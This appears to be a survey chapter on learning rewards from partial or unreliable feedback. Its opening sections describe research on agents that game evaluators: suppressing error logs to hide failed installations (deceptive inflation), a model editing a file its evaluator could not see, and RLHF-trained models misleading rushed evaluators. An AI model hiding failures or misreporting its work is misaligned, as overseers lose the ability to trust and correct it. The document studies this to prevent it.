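If the learner doesn't know that the second evaluator is often guessing, it concludes that the tasks differ by only 0.15 instead of 1. It still chooses the right task, but it would underestimate the value of further evidence.

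Random guesses cancel out, but mistaken beliefs don't. An evaluator who sees part of a run usually fills in the rest from what they expect. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this by giving the evaluator an observation $o$, such as a log file, and a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$, the probability they assign to each run $\tau$ after seeing $o$. The evaluator compares expected returns under these beliefs:

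$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B(\cdot \mid o_1)}[G(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B(\cdot \mid o_2)}[G(\tau)]\big)\Big)$$

A standard learner assumes that the evaluator saw the runs themselves. If each run always produces the same observation, the learner infers the apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)$, which is the return the evaluator expects after seeing the observation from $\tau$. The agent then maximises how good its runs look to the evaluator.

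### Hiding failures and paying for proof

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a driver, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that works only with the driver. Success adds 10, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. If the log shows only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure.

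| What the agent did | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Installed CUDA successfully, with or without error messages | 11 | 11 |
| Failed openly | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid it | −5 | −2 |

The first and last rows produce the same log, so both look like the average of 1 and −5. If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that leaves error messages on has an average return of 3.5 and appears to have 3.5. An agent that suppresses them has an average return of 3 but appears to have 4.5, so RLHF selects it. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

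An evaluator who knew the agent's policy would be suspicious enough, because this agent never stops after installing the driver, so a log that mentions only the driver always means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that a policy's apparent and true values are equal if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider this assumption unrealistic.

The evaluator can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and may try to add the package NumPy, worth 5 more. The NumPy installation succeeds half the time. Failure subtracts 1 and appears in the log. Success leaves no message unless the agent has turned on detailed logging, in which case the message subtracts 1 because the evaluator dislikes reading long logs. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, it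 values a silent success at $1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$ instead of 6. Trying to install NumPy with the default settings therefore has an average true return of 3 but appears to the evaluator to have a return of 0.75. Detailed logging has an average true return of 2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so the agent chooses it even though the default settings are better.

If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent does better by not trying at all. The evaluator then estimates the return from stopping after Python at 5.5, although the true return is 1.

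Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF selects a worse policy because of what the evaluator can't see, at least one of these two things has happened. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its apparent value, and $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

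The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must also be higher. The evaluator either overestimates the selected policy more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification because the agent gives up true reward to look better. The proof assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

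Lang and Forré describe several experiments in which agents took advantage of what an evaluator didn't see. In 2017, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved of it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported that a language model altered a file unseen by a simulated evaluator, which then treated the model's checklist as complete. In the same year, Wen and colleagues found that language models trained with RLHF could mislead people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

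### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover

One remedy is to tell the learner what the evaluator believes after each observation, so that it can fit the formula with beliefs instead of the standard one. Even then, some differences between return functions may leave every choice unchanged. Write the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that turns the return of each run into the expected return after each observation, and let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits the evaluator's choices exactly when

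$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

for some constant $c$. The condition on $G'$ means that it averages to zero under every belief the evaluator may form, and that it comes from some reward function. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of the two rewards from their choices. Adding 100 to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it would not change any of their comparisons. But an agent that maximises this new reward suppresses its error messages, even though the learner has described the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

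In the NumPy example, other runs resolve the ambiguity, even though the evaluator never sees whether the agent stopped after installing Python or went on to install NumPy silently. A visible failure to install NumPy lowers the return by 1, which the learner can find by comparing a failure without Python with a run in which the agent did nothing. Installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy has a return of 0, so stopping after Python must have a return of 1. An evaluator who gives silent success a 10% chance values the ambiguous log at 1.5. If $x$ is the return of a silent success, then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1x = 1.5$, so $x = 6$.

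Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The standard learner never found the best policy. The learner with the correct belief model found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the choices didn't fully determine the returns, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when the choices do fully determine the returns, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

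### Describing beliefs in terms of features

For a real task, nobody could write down how likely an evaluator thinks every possible sequence of events is. People rarely think in such terms anyway. Lang and Forré assume instead that the evaluator thinks in features, such as how scary a story is or whether a program contains a security flaw. Let $\lambda_\omega(\tau)$ be the amount of feature $\omega$ in a run and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ the amount that the evaluator believes is there after seeing $o$. If $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator likes the feature, then

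$$G(\tau) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\tau)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

where $G_{\mathcal O}$ is the evaluator's rating. The main analysis uses ratings because they are simpler, and an appendix treats comparisons.

In one example, a child rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The learner knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moralising the child finds in each story. By solving four equations with four unknowns, the learner finds that the child values these features at −2, 2, 1 and −1. It can then predict the child's rating of any other story whose features it knows.

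The method fails if the evaluator never notices a feature. Suppose they rate several programs, one of which has a security flaw they don't notice. No equation then includes the reward for a flaw, so that reward could be anything, including a large positive number. Adding one program with a flaw that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. If they rate a valid program at 1 and the same program with a visible flaw at −4, the flaw must be worth −5. The learner can then work out that the program with the unnoticed flaw is worth −4, although the evaluator rated it at 1.

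In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes they saw in the examples. Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. If we knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three stories would have been enough to learn the child's tastes.

The correction requires a learner that can detect the flaw and knows that the evaluator missed it. Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the evaluator's exact features. They say one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the other allows. A model that covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity gives the correct returns, even if its features differ from the evaluator's. But a more flexible model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied examples.

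To build such a model, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a large neural network as the list of features. Work with sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into simpler components, suggests that weighted sums of the activity correspond to concepts people recognise. The network would also have to represent the evaluator's beliefs, including mistaken ones. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré report no experiments with it.

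### Agents that hide information to help

An agent that hides its errors to get better ratings is pursuing the wrong objective. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever keep information from that person.

Often it would do the opposite. Suppose an assistant tries to install some software, the installation works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that has the same reward function as the person would therefore turn logging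 on, which reveals its failures.

But in three situations, even this assistant may have a reason to hide something. In the first, it knows something it can't say. For example, a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal on its own takes information away, but a person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shorter list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both act optimally, the assistant never needs a policy that leaves the person less informed overall. If it can send messages freely, it doesn't need to remove anything from the list either.

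In the second situation, the assistant wants to learn what the person prefers. For example, a person might care a great deal whether a computer has a fast graphics processor and very little who made its main processor. If the two available computers differ only in the maker, the assistant learns nothing important from the person's choice. If it makes one of them appear to have a graphics processor, it learns the stronger preference and can use it in later decisions. The person could convey this preference through a prearranged code, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. If the person and the assistant could communicate in both directions, the assistant would not need to present a false choice.

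The third situation arises when the person makes mistakes. One of two settings for a command is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better. With $\beta = 1$, a person who reads the summary chooses between an average value of 4 and a value of 0, and earns about 3.93. A person who reads the manual earns about 3.86, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. The summary is better here only because this model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more seems to be at stake.

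Emmons and colleagues also simulated a product choice in which the person and the assistant had different information about the products. The assistant could steer the person away from a product by hiding it, but this also discarded what the person knew about it. The more information the assistant had that the person lacked, the stronger its reason to hide products.

These results make it harder to judge an agent by a single action. Removing an item from a list could be part of a deception or the only way to give a useful warning, and which one it is depends on the agent's whole policy.

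### Evaluators whose state of mind changes

The evaluators described so far may lack information, but their preferences don't change. A person reading a long answer, however, may become amused, bored or frustrated partway through, and this affects how they judge the rest. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden internal state $u_h$ that depends on everything that has happened up to step $h$. The evaluator's reward at that step is $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$. The learner sees neither the internal state nor the reward, only random feedback that depends on the reward, or on the difference between two rewards if the evaluator compares two runs.

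Here the evaluator's mood partly determines how good a run is. An answer that frustrates its reader is worse for that reason, and the learner isn't supposed to correct for the frustration. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, treat a mistaken belief as an error that makes the evaluator's judgement differ from the true return.

A learner could handle internal states by treating the whole history as the current state, but with ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are up to $40^{10}$ histories, or about $10^{16}$. Kausik and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by learning the environment and the evaluator separately. The environment's next state depends only on its current state and action, so the learner needs the full history only to predict the feedback. The paper's guarantees assume that the history fully determines the internal state, so they don't cover moods caused by events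 outside that history.

Feedback during a run can help far more than feedback at the end. Kausik and colleagues compare the task to opening a combination lock that clicks when all the digits so far are correct. With four digits and ten settings for each, someone who always hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries, while someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need 10,000. They propose an analysis in which learning gets harder in proportion to the number of settings per digit instead of the number of combinations. Checking each step of a mathematical proof has a similar advantage. But a click depends only on whether the digits so far are correct. If an evaluator instead rewards steps for looking promising, the learner may again treat means as ends.

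When both attempts in a comparison have real consequences, for example when a user has to read two answers, both should come from policies that could still be the best. Kausik and colleagues have the learner follow this rule and compare the pair of such policies whose difference is most uncertain. In the two-task example, the learner chooses A for both attempts once it is confident that A is the valuable task. A learner that instead treated each pair as a single action and tried to maximise the measured difference between the two attempts would keep pairing a good attempt with a bad one. It would compare A with B in all 100 rounds and earn an average of ½ per attempt, no better than an agent without evidence.

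## Rewards labelled in only some situations

In RLHF, people judge only a small part of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model has to supply rewards for the rest. In many other problems, rewards are also known in only a few situations. Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning applies this idea to rewards.

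### Two versions of the problem

Paul Christiano, and separately Dario Amodei and colleagues, discussed a first version of this problem in 2016. The agent sees its reward on only a fraction of its steps or episodes, but every episode counts towards its performance. The labelled episodes may be a random sample, or the agent may choose them. The aim is to learn faster than an agent that ignores the unlabelled episodes. Unlabelled episodes help because they still show how actions change the state. A program learning an Atari game might also find from a few labelled frames that its reward matches the score on the screen, and read its reward from the score after that.

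When labels arrive at random, the problem is a monitored MDP whose monitor shows each reward with a fixed probability. If each round of the two-task example has a one-in-ten chance of a free label, the agent guesses for about ten rounds on average. Its expected total reward is 95, compared with 99.5 if it sees every reward. Missing labels slow learning, but the agent can still eventually learn everything it could with full labels.

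The second version comes from *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016). The agent can measure its reward in some environments but never in others. A self-driving car, for example, might get a reward on closed courses but not on public roads. Formally, a labelled set $L$ and an unlabelled set $U$ are drawn from a distribution over MDPs that all have the same reward function. The agent can gather experience in both sets, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward across the whole distribution. The agent can practise in $L$ without limit, but some situations never occur there.

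### When two rules fit every label

Suppose in the labelled rooms of the two-task example, task A always has a red bin, task B always has a blue one, and A is always worth 1. The labels fit "reward A" and "reward red" equally well. The colours are swapped in some unlabelled rooms. Visiting those rooms can't show the agent which rule is correct, because without labels it would see the same things under either rule.

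The visits do show how much the question matters. If the colours are swapped in 20 of the next 100 rounds and both rules are equally likely, the agent earns 80 in the ordinary rounds and averages 10 in the swapped ones. A label in the first swapped round would raise its expected total from 90 to 99.5. If the colours were never swapped, a label would not raise the total.

Unlabelled data can therefore help an agent decide where to ask for labels. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies this choice for a fixed record of behaviour and a limited labelling budget. It assumes the learner can't keep individual rewards and so can't train a reward model. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) lets the learner keep the labels and train a reward model on them, so a label can also inform the model's predictions about other states.

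### Using past successes as demonstrations

The plant-watering agent used regression to handle unlabelled environments, training a neural network to predict the missing rewards, but such predictions can be badly wrong, as they were for the cacti. Finn and colleagues propose an alternative, semi-supervised skill generalisation (S3G), which adapts inverse reinforcement learning by using the agent's own behaviour in the environments where it could see its reward as the demonstrations.

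1. Train a policy in the labelled environments with the true reward plus the maximum-entropy model's bonus for varied behaviour.
2. Record runs of this policy and treat them as demonstrations.
3. Run the current policy in the unlabelled environments and add these runs to a pool that also contains the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the learned reward $\tilde R_\phi$ to make the demonstrations more probable.
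5. Improve the policy under the learned reward, again with the bonus, and return to step 3.

Step 4 uses the maximum-entropy assumption that a run $\tau$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. With $\mathcal D$ for the demonstrations and $\mathcal P$ for the pool, it increases

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal D}\tilde R_\phi(\tau)\ -\ \log\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal P}\frac{e^{\tilde R_\phi(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}$$

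where $q(\tau)$ is the probability of the run under the policy that produced it. The first term raises the learned reward of the demonstrations. The second pushes down the reward of everything in the pool, so a run in an unlabelled environment keeps a high reward only if it resembles a demonstration. The reward labels play no direct part in this step. They matter only because they taught the first policy what to do.

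Finn and colleagues tested S3G on simulated robots. The unlabelled environments had taller obstacles, a heavier arm or a higher wall than the labelled ones. The table gives success rates over a range of conditions that included both labelled and unlabelled environments.

| Task | Trained only with labels | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
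| Reach a target with a two-part arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

When the arm had to find its target in a camera image, S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92%.

The last column shows that an agent with access to the true reward in every situation did worse than S3G in two tasks. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it guided the policy towards the goal more gradually. Some of S3G's advantage over regression may have the same cause, so these results don't show that S3G predicted the true reward more accurately than regression did. S3G also can't identify the correct rule in the red-bin example, because the agent does task A with a red bin in every demonstration.

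### Filling in a fixed record

Much of the later work is on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed record of behaviour. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual form of the problem. All the recorded runs contain states and actions, but only some contain rewards. The learner fits a reward function to the labelled runs and uses it to predict rewards for the rest. This assumes that the same reward function applies to all the runs and that the labelled ones cover enough situations for the learner to estimate it.

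A cruder option is to record every missing reward as 0. In a monitored MDP, this can lead an agent to choose penalized actions when the penalty is unobserved. If rewards are never negative, it can only underestimate them. When rewards can be negative, filling in the lowest possible reward has the same effect. Whether the error matters depends on which steps have labels. If every step has the same chance $p$ of a label, the average recorded reward of an action is $p$ times its true average. This scales all rewards equally, so the same policy stays optimal.

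Filling in missing rewards with 0 can reverse which task looks better when some tasks are labelled more often than others. Suppose task A has a reward of 1 and labels on 10 of its 100 records, while task B has a reward of 0.5 and labels on 30 of its 40. With the missing rewards set to 0, A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.375, so the learner picks B.

Researchers nevertheless reported in 2022 that filling in missing rewards with zero made effective use of unlabelled data, in theory and in practice. One reason is that the unlabelled runs still show where actions lead, which may help the learner more than accurate rewards would. Zero is also often the correct reward, for instance when the labelled runs are successes and most of the others are failures.

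Sometimes the only labels are examples of success. The learner then knows that some runs are good, while the rest are a mixture. This is positive-unlabelled learning. If each success has the same chance $c$ of a label, then for any situation $x$

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c\,P(\text{success} \mid x)$$

A model that learns to tell labelled from unlabelled situations will therefore rank them correctly, although its estimates will be too low by a factor of $c$. The assumption fails if people label the successes that are easiest to notice. For example, if they label only successes with a red bin, the model learns to treat the colour red as a sign of success.

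### A robot arm with a few labelled runs

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these approaches on a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had four tasks, such as putting an object into a box or stacking a banana. The reward was 1 once the task was solved and 0 before that. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of which were available for learning the reward.

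In the first set of experiments, the only labels marked 181 to 371 episodes, depending on the task, as ending in success, without showing when the success happened. The simplest method used no reward model and gave a reward of 1 to every step of these episodes and 0 to every other step. ORIL, an earlier method, trained a reward model on the same labels and corrected for successes among the unlabelled episodes.

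Konyushkova and colleagues' own method used the order of events. It labelled the early part of each successful episode 0 and the rest 1, since the arm can't have finished the task at the start. It then split the data in half and trained a reward model on each half. Each model relabelled the half it had not seen, and the new labels were used to train the next pair of models. Without the split, a model could have memorised its own earlier predictions.

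An agent that copied the successful episodes scored between a third and two thirds as much as an agent with the true rewards. The simplest method did worse than copying in two tasks. ORIL did considerably better than copying. The method with relabelling was consistently among the best, and in several cases came close to the agent with the true rewards.

A second set of experiments used step-by-step labels, but for only 16 to 47 episodes per task. When the reward model was trained on these alone, the agent sometimes did no better than copying. Adding the unlabelled episodes, with every reward set to 0, brought the agent's score close to what it achieved with the true rewards. Labelling eight times as many episodes then made little difference.

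These numbers exclude the labels needed to choose between reward models. For that, the researchers labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task, which in every task was more than the number of training episodes with step-by-step labels. They also drew the labelled successes at random, so the assumption behind positive-unlabelled learning was close to true by design.

The results also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. The main algorithm imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem to lead to high rewards, so a moderately wrong reward does limited damage. A second algorithm, D4PG, learned something in every task from the true rewards but failed completely with a learned reward.

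Later work has focused on preventing overestimates, because an agent that maximises predicted rewards is drawn to situations where the prediction is too high. Hu et al. (2023), in *The Provable Benefit of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty from the learned reward before using it on unlabelled data. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is applied to deep brain stimulation, uses a lower bound on the reward. If one action has a predicted reward of 0.9, give or take 0.5, and another has 0.6, give or take 0.1, the lower bounds are 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent prefers the second. Earlier pessimistic methods put the bound on long-term values or on the transition function, which is more complicated.

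Pessimism doesn't help in the red-bin example if the learner has considered only "reward red", because the learner will also be confident about the reward in the swapped rooms.

### Unlabelled behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

Unlabelled runs can also supplement demonstrations. Someone learning to drive might have one run by an expert and many by other drivers of unknown skill. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026) present MESSI, an algorithm for this case, in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper was posted online in April 2026, but the work appears to be much older, since Finn and colleagues cited a 2015 conference paper with the same authors and nearly the same title.

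MESSI assumes that similar runs deserve similar rewards. Write the reward of a run $\zeta$ as $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, where $f_\zeta$ contains its feature totals and $\theta$ the weights. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the expert's runs most probable, less a multiple of the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2(l+u)}\sum_{\zeta,\zeta'} s(\zeta,\zeta')\,\big(\theta^\top f_\zeta - \theta^\top f_{\zeta'}\big)^2$$

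where $l$ and $u$ are the numbers of expert and unlabelled runs, and $s(\zeta,\zeta')$ measures how similar two runs are. A large difference in reward is expensive for two similar runs and costs almost nothing for two very different ones.

In a simulated test on a four-lane highway, the expert avoided collisions but also always stayed on the left, which the true reward didn't require. As with the red bin, the demonstration alone could not show whether the left-hand lanes mattered. The learner had this one run and 20 unlabelled ones. When at least 15% of the unlabelled runs came from drivers with the expert's reward, MESSI had fewer collisions and off-road episodes than the version without unlabelled data. The unlabelled runs gave no direct information about the reward, so the improvement came from the assumption about similarity. When none of them came from drivers with the expert's reward,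 MESSI did slightly worse than the version without unlabelled data, and adding more unlabelled runs made it worse still.

Audiffren and colleagues also tried a method that weighted each run by its probability under the current reward estimate, re-estimated the reward, and repeated. It did well for a few rounds and then deteriorated, because errors in the estimate affected the weights, which in turn made the estimate worse. The learner could not stop at the best round because it could not measure its policy's true quality.

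In some problems, labels other than the reward are missing. Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation*, learn from conversations in which only some actions have labels.

### Reward models that label their own training data

In self-training, a model labels new examples and then learns from those labels, called pseudo-labels. These labels contain no new evidence about the true reward. Suppose an agent in the two-task example gives world $w_A$ a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. It predicts that A is valuable, records the prediction as if it were a reading from a gauge that is right 80% of the time, and updates its odds to 16 to 1. A second round raises the odds to 64 to 1. The agent has not seen any rewards, and if the world is $w_B$, it has become more confident in the wrong world.

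Self-training can still improve a reward model, because a network doesn't learn everything that its data support. Suppose the model learns from labelled answers that clear explanations are good, and the unlabelled answers with clear explanations also tend to cite evidence. Training on pseudo-labels can then lead the model to give higher rewards to answers that cite evidence, even when their explanations are less clear. This helps if citing evidence makes an answer better, but does harm if evidence merely tends to accompany clear explanations.

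Researchers have recently applied self-training to the reward models used for language models. *GRAM-R²* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on labelled comparisons. The model judges a batch of unlabelled pairs, a second model writes a justification for each judgement, and the reward model trains on the results before it judges the next batch. The paper describes the spread of errors from wrong judgements as a principal challenge and adds a step to filter out those judgements. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) needs only single unlabelled answers instead of unlabelled pairs. It learns a reward threshold and treats answers above it as winners and the rest as losers.

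The safeguards in this work mostly try to prevent early mistakes from becoming permanent:

- *LEASE* (2024), a method for offline learning from comparisons, keeps only pseudo-labels with high confidence and low uncertainty, and bounds the harm from the errors that remain.
- *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the model's current judgement of an example with the average of its earlier ones, so a temporary change has less effect.
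- *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, trains first on real labels alone. It then replaces all the pseudo-labels in every round, restarts the reward model from random weights, and uses only real labels to calibrate its confidence.

Consistency and confidence can identify labels that the model might easily have got wrong by chance, but not mistakes that it makes consistently. The real labels that *PerSPL* uses for calibration can reveal a consistent mistake only if they include cases where it occurs.

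### Rewards from a majority vote

A language model can also train without any labels or a separate reward model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has the model answer each problem several times and rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ answers, its reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \mathrm{Maj}(a_1,\dots,a_n)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

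*SeRL* (2025) uses the same reward for problems that the model wrote itself. It describes efficiency as one benefit, because a single answer after training can be as good as a vote among many answers was before.

The vote is a useful signal if the model is usually right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. For a problem with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that a single answer is correct. If $\rho$ is above ½, the majority can be wrong only by bad luck, and the chance of this with $m$ answers is at most

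$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If $\rho$ is below ½, the majority tends to be wrong, and adding answers makes an error more likely. With $\rho = 0.4$, the majority is wrong about 79% of the time with 15 answers and 98% with 101. With $\rho = 0.6$, these figures fall to 21% and 2%.

Training can then reinforce the error. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, rewarding the most probable answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer earns reward, becomes more common, and wins the next vote by a wider margin. The share of majority answers that are wrong also rises sharply on harder problems, where the model has most to learn.

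Training on majority votes has improved a model's accuracy, although this argument would suggest that it can only make a model more consistent. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which such training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers on a mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%, so many of those answers must have changed from wrong to right.

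Their explanation is that each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to weights that all problems share, so the model doesn't learn each problem separately. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for their main model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the step still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them because the changes from the rest of the batch outweighed those from the wrong label.

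Wrong labels cancel out if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each true reward $r$, either 0 or 1, has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. The average reward the model receives is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its problem, so the constant $\varepsilon$ drops out. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the model still moves in the right direction on average, but only 40% as far. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that flipping up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction intact. The direction was lost when they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, because these errors consistently favoured short answers.

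In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to each other as random errors. The model updates computed from votes and from true rewards pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. The results of the two kinds of training still diverged over time, and the model trained on true rewards ended with more accurate majority answers on new problems. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when the model has the same misconception about many problems, or when it sees the same problems so often that its errors accumulate.

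Other experiments show that results depend on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model specialised in mathematics performed stably on mathematics problems when it trained on majority votes. A general model of similar size, trained the same way on science questions, got worse after its reward rose sharply. When the reward was the model's own confidence, training collapsed in both cases, after about 200 steps for the mathematics model.

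A rising reward is therefore no evidence of improvement, because the model can earn it just by giving more consistent answers. Wang and colleagues make training more cautious on problems where the vote is split, and their method equalled or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 tests. But unless somebody checks the answer, the method can't distinguish a clear majority for a wrong answer from one for a right answer.

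## Combining a cheap, unreliable signal with a few verified outcomes

Developers of language-model agents can often check a few outcomes with a full test or an expert's review, but these are too expensive to use on more than a small share of attempts. A program can rate every attempt at almost no cost, so the learner has a proxy for every episode and a verified outcome for only a few.

A simple approach uses the verified outcome where there is one and the proxy everywhere else. Suppose the learner checks 5% of episodes, the proxy is always 0.9, and the true success rate is 0.5. The average reward is then $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.88$, however many episodes there are. This bias can reverse a decision. If the proxy in the two-task example is 0.9 for task A and 0.6 for task B in both worlds, the averages in world $w_B$ are 0.855 for A and 0.62 for B. The agent keeps choosing A,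 even though A's true reward is 0 in that world.

*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network on true rewards to estimate the missing ones, and collects more true rewards as the agent's behaviour changes. This made training far faster on problems such as designing molecules, where evaluating a state can require a long simulation. But the agent can still exploit the network's errors.

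The learner can also discard the unchecked episodes. This introduces no bias if it chooses which episodes to check at random, but only about 50 of 1,000 episodes remain to learn from.

### The doubly robust estimate

The doubly robust estimate uses every episode and removes the proxy's bias. Let $f$ be the predicted outcome of an episode, based on the proxy, and $Y$ the true outcome. The learner checks with probability $p$, and $V$ is 1 if it checks and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for training is

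$$R = f + \frac{V}{p}(Y - f)$$

Without a check, $R$ is just the prediction. With one, the learner adds the prediction's error, multiplied by $1/p$ to make up for the episodes it didn't check. Averaged over the random decision to check, the reward is

$$(1-p)\,f + p\left(f + \frac{Y-f}{p}\right) = f + (Y - f) = Y$$

The prediction cancels, so the estimate is unbiased whatever $f$ is. In the example with the misleading proxy, the average rewards in $w_B$ are now 0 for A and 1 for B. The learner must know $p$, which must be above zero, and compute $f$ without using the result of the current check. The decision to check can't depend on the hidden outcome.

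The drawback is that the large corrections make individual rewards noisy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \left(\frac1p - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big]$$

With $f = 0.9$, a true success rate of 0.5 and $p = 0.05$, an unchecked episode has a reward of 0.9, a checked success 2.9 and a checked failure −17.1. The variance per episode is $0.25 + 19 \times 0.41 \approx 8.0$, so the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{8.0/1000} \approx 0.09$. The table shows how this changes with the prediction.

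| Prediction | Variance of $R$ | Standard error, 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 9.75 | 0.099 |
| Always 0.9 | 8.04 | 0.090 |
| Always 0.5 | 5.00 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 for successes, 0.1 for failures | 0.44 | 0.021 |
| None needed, every episode checked | 0.25 | 0.016 |

Averaging the outcomes of the 50 or so checked episodes, without any predictions, gives a standard error of about 0.07, so using a bad prediction is worse than using none. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the prediction by an adjustable weight. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as the average of the checked outcomes alone.

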